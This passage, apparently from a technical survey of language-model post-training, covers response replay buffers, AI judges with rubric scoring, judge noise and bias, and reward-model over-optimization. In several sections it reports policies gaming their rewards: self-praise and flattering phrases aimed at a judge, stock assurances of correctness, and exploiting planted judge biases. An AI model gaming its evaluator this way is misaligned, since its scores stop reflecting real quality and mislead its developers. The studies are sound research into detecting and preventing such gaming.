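| Replay, groups with the most varied rewards | 11.4% | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| Replay by size of advantage | 11.8% | 16.5% | 29.4% |

The 4-billion-parameter model's gain of 1.7 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs of the new method, and a single run with an 8-billion-parameter model showed no gain. The effect was larger when the 4-billion-parameter model had several attempts at each problem. The share of problems it solved at least once rose from 42.0% to 48.9%, so this form of replay did not make its solutions too uniform.

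Even when replayed responses were carefully selected, keeping them for 60 updates instead of 10 lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 16.6% to 15.3%, and the share of problems it solved at least once from 32.4% to 26.7%. Clipping affected fewer than 1% of the replayed tokens in both cases, so it did little to limit the harm from older responses.

### How much generation replay saves

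Neither of these methods saves much generation. In ExGRPO, one in sixteen training responses comes from the buffer. Yoo and colleagues' method generates as many new responses per update as ordinary GRPO and also trains on stored ones, which increases the learner's computation. At equal training compute, their 4-billion-parameter model was 0.75 points more accurate on four competition benchmarks and had used 14% fewer prompts.

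*ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses replay mainly to save time. In its asynchronous system, the learner fills its batch with stored responses when too few new ones have arrived. The buffer keeps only responses from the latest two versions of the model, and at most half of a batch can be replayed. Each replayed response gets half the usual weight, so replay contributes at most a third of the update.

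The two limits address a tradeoff between noise and bias. Suppose fresh responses give an unbiased gradient with variance $v_F$, stored ones give a gradient with variance $v_R$ and a bias of at most $\Delta$, and the two errors are uncorrelated. If replay makes up a share $a$ of the update, the expected squared error is at most

$$(1-a)^2v_F+a^2(v_R+\Delta^2)$$

If both variances are 1 and $\Delta^2=2$, the limit is 1 without replay and falls to 0.75 at the best replay share, one quarter. With $\Delta^2=10$, the best share is only one twelfth, and a share of one third would raise the limit to 1.67. A little replay always helps in this model, but the useful amount shrinks quickly as responses become outdated. The bias must also include any overfitting to responses the learner has just used.

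The team tested ReFlow on mathematics and programming with Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, on up to 128 GPUs. Throughput was 1.07 to 2.06 times that of existing synchronous and asynchronous systems, with comparable training rewards. Throughput counts every token the learner processes, including replayed ones, so it overstates the gain if the model learns less from a response the second time. But rewards also rose faster in wall-clock time, so at least part of the speedup is real. ReFlow also moves GPUs between generation and training as needed and schedules generation more efficiently, and the reported results don't separate the effects of these changes from that of replay. In another experiment, reusing a fixed share of the previous step's responses without ReFlow's other controls slowed learning and lowered the final reward.

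The time replay can save depends on which stage is slower. In the earlier timing example, the bound for a lag of one was 190 s per step, of which ordinary generation took 60 s. Replaying half of each batch would cut ordinary generation to 30 s and lower the bound to 160 s. If training is slower than generation, as it was for the 2.8-billion-parameter model in the summarization experiments, replay saves little or no time in an asynchronous system.

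The methods also differ widely in how much they reuse:

| Method | How it picks stored responses | When it drops them | Replayed share | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBA on summaries | By reward, at any age | No age limit | Half of the prompts drawn from the whole buffer | Preference reward model |
| ExGRPO | Medium difficulty, lowest entropy | When the model always solves the problem | 6% of responses | Mathematics; small test with a preference reward model |
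| Yoo and colleagues | Size of advantage | After 10 updates | One third of responses | Mathematics |
| ReFlow | At random | After one further model version | Up to half of responses | Mathematics and code |

### Rebuilding a training run from its responses

Researchers can test how much a model can learn from stored data alone by saving every response from a finished run. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved 1,000 batches from a run that trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on math problems with checked answers. They then returned to the starting model and repeated the same updates on the saved batches in the original order.

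With identical arithmetic, replaying the stored responses would reproduce the original run. In practice, small numerical differences grew until accuracy on MATH-500 fell to nearly zero by update 100. Truncating the importance ratios delayed the failure until about update 600.

The baseline explains how small differences can grow. Let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote a batch, $p$ its success rate on a prompt and $\mu^+$ the distribution of its correct responses. With a reward of 1 or 0 and $p$ as the baseline, the average update is proportional to

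$$p\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu^+}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]\Big)$$

The left term moves the model toward correct responses, while the right term moves it away from all responses generated by the old policy. The right term averages to zero when the model and the old policy are identical, but once they differ, it drives them further apart.

Sheng and colleagues then dropped the rewards and trained the starting model to imitate all the saved responses, right and wrong, with one update per batch. This pulls the model back toward the policy that generated the batch. The new model followed the original learning curve with an average gap of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points on four benchmarks.

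The order of the batches strongly affected accuracy. With the batches in reverse order, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to 57% as training reached the earliest responses. A buffer that never drops old responses can cause the same decline if the learner imitates them regardless of reward.

A model trained repeatedly on only the final batch (4,096 responses, or 0.1% of the archive) scored within one percentage point of the original model on mathematics and on a set of logic puzzles. A smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, needed the last 50 batches to come equally close on GSM8K. A different model, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, learned about as much from the archive as from new responses written by the fully trained 1.7-billion-parameter model, as measured by two mathematics benchmarks.

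These savings apply only after someone has completed a full run. *RLEP* (2025) takes a less extreme approach, mixing correct responses from an earlier run with new ones so that the model continues to explore. The recovery experiments on language models all used automatic checks. In preference training, imitating an archive would also copy any habits the policy had developed by exploiting the reward model.

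### Replaying preference pairs

Iterative DPO alternates between generating preference pairs and training on them. Later rounds could reuse the pairs from earlier rounds, but usually discard them. The algorithm in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) starts each round with an empty dataset. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) also trains only on the current round's pairs, but suggests that adding earlier pairs might improve results further and leaves this to future work.

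Indirect evidence favors training on fresh pairs. *AIPO* (2024) divided a fixed number of pairs among different numbers of rounds and found that more rounds with fewer pairs each gave better peak performance and more stable training. But the reference policy also changed with every round, so the benefit may not come only from newer responses. Training over several rounds also worsened the model's tendency toward long answers.

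The effect of replaying a pair also depends on the reference policy. With a fixed reference, replaying a pair that the policy has already learned has little effect, because DPO now gives it little weight. If the current policy becomes the new reference, the weight returns to its starting value, and DPO again raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A team that replays pairs while updating the reference would need to limit how often it reuses each pair, or a few old labels could cause the policy to drift steadily.

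Some newer methods do keep a store. *SVSR* (2026), which trains models to check and correct their reasoning about images, adds new pairs to a buffer in each round. The buffer has a maximum size, and the method can remove pairs that are outdated or no longer useful. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) trains a generator together with a critic, a second model that judges its responses. It stores examples on which the two fail to reach a valid, correct judgment, has the current models try them again later, and removes each example once they succeed. The models write new responses each time, so the data does not become stale, but this kind of replay does not reduce the amount of text they have to generate.

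## Producing and reusing AI feedback

An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores responses in place of a person. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about $1 or more, and an AI label less than one cent. At that price, a team can afford to label responses during training, as soon as the model being trained writes them. The team must then decide which judgments to keep and which to request again.

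### Labeling once or throughout training

In the oldest method, the judge stays outside the training loop. It replaces people in the usual RLHF sequence by labeling the response pairs used to train the reward model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the judge picks the response that better fits a written principle. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024) found that labels from an off-the-shelf model worked about as well as human feedback on summarization and on helpful and harmless dialogue.

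In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma et al. (2024) attribute many such gains to using a stronger model for feedback than for fine-tuning data. Teams often fine-tuned their starting model on answers from a model such as GPT-3.5, then used GPT-4 as the judge. This difference accounted for nearly all of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone did better than the existing AI feedback methods.

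*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the judge during training. In online DPO and similar methods, the judge replaces the reward model and chooses between two new responses from the policy. Judges tend to favor a response for its position, so the judge sees each pair in both orders and the system averages the two results.

The policy was the smallest PaLM 2 model (XS), and the judge was the largest (L). Human raters compared the policy trained with online DPO to one trained with offline DPO on existing human-labeled pairs. On summaries, they preferred the online version in 64% of comparisons and the offline version in 8%. The split was 59% to 20% on helpfulness and 60% to 4% on harmlessness. On summaries, offline DPO began to overfit after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving.

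The online version had fresher responses but also a different labeler. Runs with smaller labelers show how much the labeler matters. The table gives online DPO's win rates on summaries, with Gemini Pro as the evaluator.

| Judge during training | Against the starting model | Against offline DPO with human labels | Against reinforcement learning from human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 82% | 36% | 50% |
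| PaLM 2 S | 87% | 47% | 64% |
| PaLM 2 L | 95% | 82% | 87% |

When the judge was no larger than the policy, online DPO lost to offline DPO, so fresh responses did not make up for poor labels. Human raters saw a smaller gap, scoring online DPO 3.41 out of 5 and offline DPO 3.46. A weak judge can still be useful, since on helpfulness the S model trained with labels from the smaller XS judge beat offline DPO in 59% of comparisons.

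Guo and colleagues also ran online DPO with a reward model trained on AI labels instead of querying the judge directly. The resulting policy won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained on the judge's choices. They suggest the reward model became less accurate as the policy's responses moved away from those in the reward model's training data. The reward model may also have reproduced the judge's choices poorly from the start, and the test does not separate these explanations.

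### Scoring against written criteria

A judge can also score one response at a time against a list of criteria, often called a rubric. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Some criteria are strict, such as including exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period. Others are general principles, such as using clear and engaging language.

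Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, write the criteria before training, from the prompt alone, and reuse them for every response. The judge decides whether a response meets criterion $i$ fully, partly or not at all, which gives $v_i$ a value of 1, 0.5 or 0. If $w_i$ is the criterion's weight, the score $s_r$ and the reward $R$ are

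$$s_r=\frac{\sum_iw_iv_i}{\sum_iw_i},\qquad R=\frac{s_r+s_c+\alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

Here $s_g$ is the judge's overall rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and $s_c$ is the share of automatically checked requirements, such as a word limit, that the response meets. If a prompt has no such requirements, the reward is $(s_r+\alpha s_g)/(1+\alpha)$.

Suppose the curator's criteria have weights of 5, 5 and 2, and a response fully meets the first and third but gets half credit for the second. Its score is $9.5/12\approx0.79$. If it also passes its automatic check and gets an overall rating of 0.7, its reward is 0.83 for $\alpha=1$. Weng and colleagues reduce $\alpha$ from 1 to 0 during training because responses to the same prompt become more alike in overall quality, so the overall rating distinguishes them less well.

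They compared several rewards on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows average scores on two instruction-following benchmarks and one writing benchmark.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 40.3 |
| Skywork, a preference-trained reward model | 44.2 |
| Criteria only | 47.2 |
| Criteria and overall rating | 47.8 |
| Criteria, overall rating and automatic checks | 49.9 |

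The Skywork model was an off-the-shelf one, so this doesn't show that written criteria would beat a reward model trained for the same prompts.

Each list of criteria was used for about 32 responses. Training ran for about 800 steps, each using 32 prompts with 16 responses per prompt, so it passed through the 13,000 prompts about twice. This reuse matters because writing the lists can take a lot of compute. An open model with 397 billion parameters took six hours on 16 GPUs to write criteria for 1,865 prompts. At that rate, 13,000 prompts would take about 670 GPU-hours, as much as training the 7-billion-parameter policy. GPT-5, which wrote the criteria for the main experiments, handled the 1,865 prompts in about ten minutes through its API. Replacing it with the open model lowered the full reward's score on RewardBench v2, a test of how well a system ranks responses, only from 85.1 to 84.5.

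### When the model judges itself

A team without a stronger judge can use the policy itself as the judge. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K this way. The model wrote a solution, then judged whether it was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to that of training with the true answers. A judge that changed with the policy did about as well as a frozen copy of the starting model.

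When training continued far beyond this point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with stock assurances that the answer had to be right. Averaging the model's own judgments with those of three frozen models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the correct answer for 10% of prompts kept accuracy stable, and even 1% largely prevented the decline. For preference feedback, a small set of trusted human labels might have the same effect, but this experiment doesn't test that.

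*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) explains the failure as a feedback loop in which a model gives too much reward to mistakes it is confident about, which reinforces them. The paper's remedy combines rewards from several different models, adjusts the mixture during training, and accounts for the models' disagreement when selecting responses. On reasoning tasks, this method did 6.2% better than the best self-rewarding method and came within 3.6% of training with verifiable rewards.

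These two results on combining judges need not conflict. Rentschler and Roberts used a plain average that included the policy's own judgment, and they deliberately trained past the peak. Failure was detectable in both papers because the tasks had correct answers. In open-ended writing, a rising self-assigned score would look like progress even if the writing were not improving.

### Which judgments stay useful

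A judge's choice between two fixed texts depends on the prompt, the texts, the judge and its instructions, not on which model wrote the texts or when. An old label therefore remains as valid as when it was made while the judge and criteria are unchanged, even if the learner policy has since been updated thousands of times. The judge may favor a certain model's style, as *One Bias After Another* (2026) found with reward models, but that bias was in the label from the start.

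A preference label becomes less relevant as the policy changes. If a policy writes curt and polite responses equally often, half of its response pairs contain one of each. Once it writes polite responses 98% of the time, only about 4% of new pairs do. The old labels favoring polite responses over curt ones are still correct, but they contain little information about which of two polite responses is better.

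Scores against written criteria remain valid under the same conditions, but the advantages computed from them do not. A score of 0.7 is above average when the response's group averages 0.5, but below average once the policy's responses average 0.8. A team should therefore store the scores and recompute the advantages.

Scores are also easier to recombine than pairwise choices. Sixteen responses to one prompt need 16 scores, but comparing every pair takes 120 judgments, or 240 if each pair is judged in both orders. A response that has already been scored can be reused in a new group without another call to the judge. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found that AI scores agreed with human preferences more often than an AI judge's pairwise choices did.

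Suppose a team has 100,000 labeled pairs and wants to train on 400,000 more, a judge call costs one cent, and scoring a response with a small reward model costs a hundredth of a cent. The options compare as follows.

| Option | New responses | Judge calls | Cost of feedback | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse each stored label four times | None | None | $0 | Old text, old judge |
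| Relabel the stored pairs once, then use each four times | None | 100,000 | $1,000 | Old text, newer judge |
| Train a reward model on the stored labels and score new pairs | 800,000 | None | $80, plus training the reward model | New text, imitation of the old judge |
| Ask the judge about new pairs | 800,000 | 400,000 | $4,000 | New text, current judge |

Judging each pair in both orders would double the cost of the relabeling and online options. Having people label 400,000 new pairs at $1 each would cost $400,000.

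Relabeling updates the judgments but keeps the old text. It makes sense when the judge has improved or the criteria have changed, but it doesn't help when the old responses no longer represent what the policy writes. A trained reward model can score new text with little compute, but its accuracy depends on how well it generalizes. Poor generalization is one possible reason the reward model did poorly in the experiment by Guo and colleagues.

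Online feedback can require many labels. In their experiments, the policy's behavior changed visibly after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 samples. An AI judge can supply that many labels, but the team considered it far too many for one person to provide to personalize a model.

### The time a judge adds

Using an AI judge takes time as well as money. Weng and colleagues measured the average time per training step over 100 steps, first with simple rules as the reward and then with an AI judge.

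| Reward | Generation and scoring | Rest of the step | Total | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 154 s | 159 s | 313 s | |
| Judge, after generation | 403 s | 160 s | 563 s | 79.9% |
| Judge, during generation | 291 s | 158 s | 449 s | 43.5% |
| Faster judge, during generation | 179 s | 158 s | 337 s | 7.7% |

When the judge scored each response as soon as it was ready, the overlap hid almost half of the judging time without making the training data any older. Switching to a faster judge saved about as much again, but the faster judge was less accurate. With the same scoring method, it scored 78.1 on RewardBench v2, compared with 85.1 for the slower judge.

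These times also leave out the judge's hardware. The team ran its judge on 16 GPUs, as many as it used to train the policy. If a single run reserved all the judge's GPUs, an overlapped step with the slower judge would take 1.4 times as long as a step with rules but use 2.9 times as much GPU time.

Gao and colleagues found that a GPU reserved for a 7-billion-parameter judge used only about 23% of its computing capacity on average. RollPacker therefore runs the judge and the policy on the same GPUs. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets both models compute at once, which made training steps up to 1.25 times as fast as sharing the GPUs without it. To save GPU memory, RollPacker keeps most of the judge's weights in the host computer's memory and loads them layer by layer. Loading some layers while computing others made scoring up to 1.4 times as fast for the longest responses.

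Scoring responses during generation sped up RollPacker's training by a factor of 1.48 for a 7-billion-parameter model, 1.35 for a 14-billion model and 1.18 for a 32-billion model. The larger models also wrote longer responses, and faster scoring matters less when responses are long. Only some of the tasks used an AI judge, so part of the gain came from running code tests earlier.

In a fully asynchronous system, a slow judge does not have to delay the learner, but it makes the data older. If the learner updates every 40 s and a response waits two minutes for its score, the response becomes three updates staler while it waits. Reusing stored judgments avoids this delay, but the responses they score are older.

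### Errors that repeat

A judge's score can be wrong in two ways. Let $r$ be the response's true quality, $b$ the judge's consistent bias for that response, and $\varepsilon$ random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the judge scores the same response $k$ times independently, the average is

$$\bar r=r+b+\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\varepsilon_j$$

Averaging $k$ scores with independent noise reduces the noise variance from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/k$ but doesn't change the bias. A stored score contains a single draw of the noise, and every reuse repeats it. If a judge picks the better response 80% of the time, the majority of three judgments is right about 90% of the time when its errors are independent, but still only 80% when it makes the same mistakes each time.

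The noise in a judge's scores can be considerable. Weng and colleagues had the judge rescore fixed groups of 16 responses ten times, using 100 prompts with requirements that a program could check. A response's advantage changed sign between runs 18.6% of the time, meaning that training should encourage the response according to one run and discourage it according to another. Adding the automatic checks reduced this to 11.8% and raised the share of rankings whose top response met every checkable requirement from 48.0% to 69.5%.

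Labels for fresh responses can become noisier as the policy becomes more consistent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict what an agent's environment will return, found that a judge's choice between two nearly equal outputs became unstable. The labels for such pairs contain little information.

Lambert describes human labels as noisy but not very biased, and AI labels as biased but not very noisy. Even a small bias can have a large effect on training. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time, the log-odds of that choice are $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO's optimal policy multiplies the probability ratio of the longer response to the shorter one by about 58, compared with the reference policy. Collecting more labels from the same judge would not correct this, because they would have the same bias.

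Stored labels give the policy less opportunity to exploit such a bias than online labeling does, as in *CroCo*'s comparison of offline and online DPO. The policies that Guo and colleagues trained online wrote much longer responses than their competitors. Human raters still scored them higher when comparing responses of similar length, so length explains only part of their success.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in a judge that scored responses against criteria. The policy learned to exploit the judge's preferences for certain wording and for self-praise on both datasets. It exploited a preference for formatting on only one dataset and a preference for tone on only the other. The paper suggests that in the two cases where the policy did not learn the exploit, it rarely produced the favored behavior and so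 had little chance to discover the reward. The time before exploitation began also varied widely, so a short run without exploitation is weak evidence that the judge is safe to use in a longer one.

Self-praise also appeared without anyone planting a bias. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the policy added flattering phrases to its predictions to raise the judge's score. The developers responded by basing part of the reward on a rule-based check that such phrases could not influence. Like Rentschler and Roberts's use of known answers, this check provided part of the training signal from outside the judge.

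Other remedies target a single bias. Judging each pair of responses in both orders counters position bias but doubles the number of judgments. *One Bias After Another* adjusts a reward model internally with little data, and this significantly reduced the biases it targeted. Changing the judge's instructions can counter length bias. When Guo and colleagues asked the judge to favor "helpful and short" responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 90, and asking for very short ones reduced it to 40. Human quality ratings also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 for short responses and 3.26 for very short ones. The starting model scored 3.19.

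### Changing the judge during a run

A team that uses an AI judge during online training can change its criteria by editing the judge's instructions, whereas a team with a reward model would have to relabel its data and retrain. But the edit also invalidates stored labels. For example, labels collected when the judge was instructed to assess only helpfulness may favor long responses that it would reject under the new instructions.

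Mixing the two sets can produce a preference that neither judge has. Suppose the old judge always prefers response A to B, the new judge always prefers B, and 60% of the labels for this pair come from the old judge. DPO learns a mild preference for A, with log-odds of 0.41. Across several pairs, labels from different judges can also form a cycle that no set of scores fits, as the majority preferences of the three labelers did in the earlier example.

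When feedback consists of scores, changing the judge can do harm even if the new judge ranks responses in the same order. Suppose the new judge scores every response 0.2 points lower than the old one. If a GRPO group mixes stored scores from the old judge with fresh scores from the new one, the freshly scored responses get lower advantages merely because the new judge scored them. If the same judge scored the whole group, the shift would cancel when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

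Some methods change the judge by design. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the responses, guided by written feedback from the more expensive Claude Opus 4.5. This requires fewer expert judgments, but scores from before and after a round of feedback may follow different standards. When a policy judges its own responses, the judge changes at every update. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between a changing judge and a frozen one, but they scored new responses throughout and did not mix in stored scores.

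Each entry in a buffer of judged responses therefore needs to include the version of the judge and its instructions, as well as the version of the policy, which is used to compute staleness. When the judge or its instructions change, the team can relabel the stored responses or discard their scores. If the team can relabel only some of them, the most useful ones to start with are those the current policy is still likely to generate.

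## Correcting a reward model that no longer fits the policy

Importance ratios don't change a response's score, which can become unreliable as the policy changes. A team usually trains the reward model once, on pairs of responses sampled from the starting model, and then uses it to score responses from every later policy. As the policy changes, its responses become less like those in the training pairs. This happens even in a synchronous system where every update uses fresh responses.

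The result is over-optimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes its usual course: the reward model's score keeps rising, while quality by human standards improves for a time and then often declines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this decline with a gold reward model. The gain in gold score follows a formula, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates as

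$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data it was trained on. $R$ peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero when $d$ is $e$ times as large. According to the formula, a policy is therefore no better than the starting model at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at which it was best. Larger reward models and more preference data reduce the problem, but larger policies don't, since their gold score peaked at a similar KL divergence. The formula also fits DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model.

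### Why more of the same data may not help

Ackermann and colleagues show that a reward model too simple to represent the true preferences may not stay accurate, however many preference pairs it is trained on.

Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long response with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0, and the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount for each step in length. The starting policy writes the short and medium responses 45% of the time each and the long one 10%. Most pairs of different responses then compare short with medium, and with unlimited Bradley-Terry labels the best fit adds about 0.35 per step. Training against this score makes responses longer. Once the policy writes the long response 45% of the time and the short one 10%, the best fit to its own pairs subtracts about 0.35 per step. Collecting more pairs from the starting policy would still give the original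 value, which is now misleading.

Let $\phi_1$ be the reward model that best fits unlimited pairs from the starting policy, and $\phi_i$ the one that best fits pairs from the current policy. By definition, $\phi_1$ cannot have a lower loss than $\phi_i$ on the current policy's pairs, and the two losses are typically equal only at the first update. A reward model that could give each length its own score would not have this problem, because with enough data it would learn 0, 1 and 0 from either policy. With limited data it could still be inaccurate on rare responses, and reweighting cannot fix that because the data contain too little information about them.

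### Reweighting the old pairs

The remedy in theory is to train the reward model on the old pairs with the same weights that would correct DPO's loss. If $\mu$ is the starting policy, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-v\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad v=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\mu(y_w\mid x)\,\mu(y_l\mid x)}$$

The labels remain valid. In the example, pairs of medium and long responses get a weight of 4.5 and pairs of short and medium ones a weight of 0.22, which changes the fit from 0.35 to −0.35. The new fit ranks the most common pairs correctly but wrongly puts the short response above the medium one. A reward model corrected this way is accurate only near the current policy.

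Ackermann and colleagues therefore combine the weights with a new KL reference, in a method they call off-policy corrected reward modeling. One round works as follows:

1. PPO trains the policy on 100,000 responses, with a KL penalty for moving away from the policy that began the round.
2. The system computes how likely the resulting policy is to write each of the original pairs, and trains a new reward model on those pairs with the weights.
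3. The resulting policy becomes the new KL reference. PPO's value function and optimizer start afresh, since both were fitted to the old reward.

The first round is ordinary PPO, and later rounds need no new labels. The experiments used the same summarization and chat tasks and the same gold reward model as the team's comparison of WPO with DPO.

| Task and model | Before | PPO | Two rounds | Three rounds |
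|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B, with GRPO instead of PPO | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The top row averages three runs, and each of the other rows reports a single run. PPO trained on as many responses as the three-round version, so longer training does not explain the gains. The largest gain, with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, is the least convincing because PPO's settings were probably poor at that size. PPO did worse there than with the 1-billion model, and worse than DPO did at the same size. The chat gains are small, and the gain on Qwen is even smaller against DPO than against PPO.

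The team also replaced the gold model with GPT-4.1 nano, which both labeled the pairs and judged the summaries. The win rate was 57.0% for PPO, 62.9% after two rounds and 70.4% after three. On eight A100 GPUs, three rounds took 653 minutes, only 19% longer than PPO, because generating responses takes far more time than retraining the reward model.

### How much the weights contribute

The exact weights would be far too noisy, as importance ratios for whole responses often are. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so keeping the same guarantee would take roughly the square of that weight times as many pairs. In the language experiments, the researchers therefore flatten the weights:

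$$w=\Big(\frac{v}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)v}\Big)^{\eta},\qquad \alpha=0.9,\quad\eta=0.001$$

The fraction is capped at 10, and 10 to the power 0.001 is 1.002, so a pair can gain at most 0.2% in weight, however much likelier it has become. A pair whose log-ratio is −100 loses about 10%. The cap made no noticeable difference in the results, and without it a log-ratio of 100 would still give a weight of only 1.1. In the example with three lengths, weights this close to equal would leave the reward model at 0.35 per step. The paper likens the power of 0.001 to a geometric mean over tokens, but for its 106-token responses that would take a power of about 0.009.

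The win rate showed no trend as the weights got stronger, which suggests that the weights were not responsible for the gains. In single two-round runs without the cap, powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. The weighting was no longer negligible at 0.03, where a log-ratio of 100 gives a weight of 20.

Tests of the method's separate parts, also single runs with Pythia 1B on summaries, suggest where most of the gain comes from.

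| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the value function and optimizer | 60.0% |
| PPO, changing the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gained 7.9 points. The full method gained 9.0 points after two rounds and 12.1 after three, or 1.1 and 4.2 points more. The weights can therefore account for at most about an eighth of the gain after two rounds and a third after three. They may account for none of it, because the extra points also include the effects of the fresh value function and of training a second reward model at all. A new reward model may make different mistakes, so tricks the policy learned for exploiting the old one may stop working. No run retrained the reward model without the weights to separate these effects. The win rates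 of repeated PPO runs in the main comparison also had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, which is larger than the 1.1-point difference after two rounds.

The results of varying how often the reward model is retrained also count against the explanation. In theory, it should be refitted after every policy update, but retraining every 25,000 or 50,000 responses worked less well than every 100,000. The researchers suspect this is because the value function is inaccurate early in each round.

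The argument about distribution shift may still hold. In a two-dimensional toy problem with a tiny reward model and unflattened importance weights, the method came close to the best policy in three rounds, while PPO stalled. The language experiments show that the whole cycle works well on summaries but give little evidence that importance weighting is the reason.

### Moving the KL reference on its own

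*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, supports this reading. They trained on the same summaries with GRPO and a fixed reward model, resetting the KL reference to the current policy every 200 updates. Resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5 0.5B. For Qwen2.5 1.5B it was about the same, 82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them. The scores are not directly comparable with those of the 2025 experiments because the algorithm and tuning differ, but resets alone can evidently produce gains as large as those of the full correction method.

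Resets may help partly by weakening the KL penalty, as repeated rounds do in OAPL, but the experiments suggest that this is not the full explanation. Resets and a weaker penalty reached similar reward model scores, but the gold score was much higher with resets. Lowering the KL coefficient each round while keeping the original reference also helped, but less than resets did.

The researchers instead point to the path that training takes. Within each round, the reward rises quickly and levels off, and then the policy gradient shrinks. Small changes to the weights then affect the score less, and the reward model's predictions for the policy's own responses agree better with the gold model. On this account, the policy moves to a region where the existing reward model is more accurate, so the reward model needs no correction. This would also explain why longer rounds work better. The supporting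 theory assumes continuous actions, though text is discrete, and it doesn't rule out the policy settling in a flat region where the reward model is wrong.

Penalizing the squared size of the gradient is a more direct way to reach such regions. On chat prompts, with GPT-4.1 nano both supplying the preferences and judging the responses, this raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate to 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for a tuned KL penalty and 49.2% for resets. Resets did not consistently outperform the ordinary KL penalty across the three model sizes tested, which fits the small chat gains in the 2025 paper.

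A stronger KL penalty towards the original model is the simplest alternative, but it mostly limits how far the policy moves from that model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a penalty raised the reward model's score at a given KL divergence without measurably raising the gold score. Ackermann and colleagues found that PPO did better with a coefficient of 0.03 than with their default of 0.05. Removing the penalty altogether can be worse, and in the chat test the same Qwen model reached only 44.2% with no regularization.

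### New labels for new responses

Collecting preferences on the current policy's responses addresses the mismatch directly and adds information that reweighting cannot. Teams do this by repeating the usual RLHF steps, and *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) cites Claude and Llama as models trained this way.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of this loop with a 410-million-parameter policy and a much larger gold model in place of human labelers. Each round added labels for 1,000 instructions. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive at that divergence. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained.

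Training the reward model on all labels collected so far worked best, partly because it had more data. But a mixture of old and new labels also did slightly better than the same number of new labels alone. The reward model still learns from the old pairs which responses are bad, and without them the policy could drift back to those responses.

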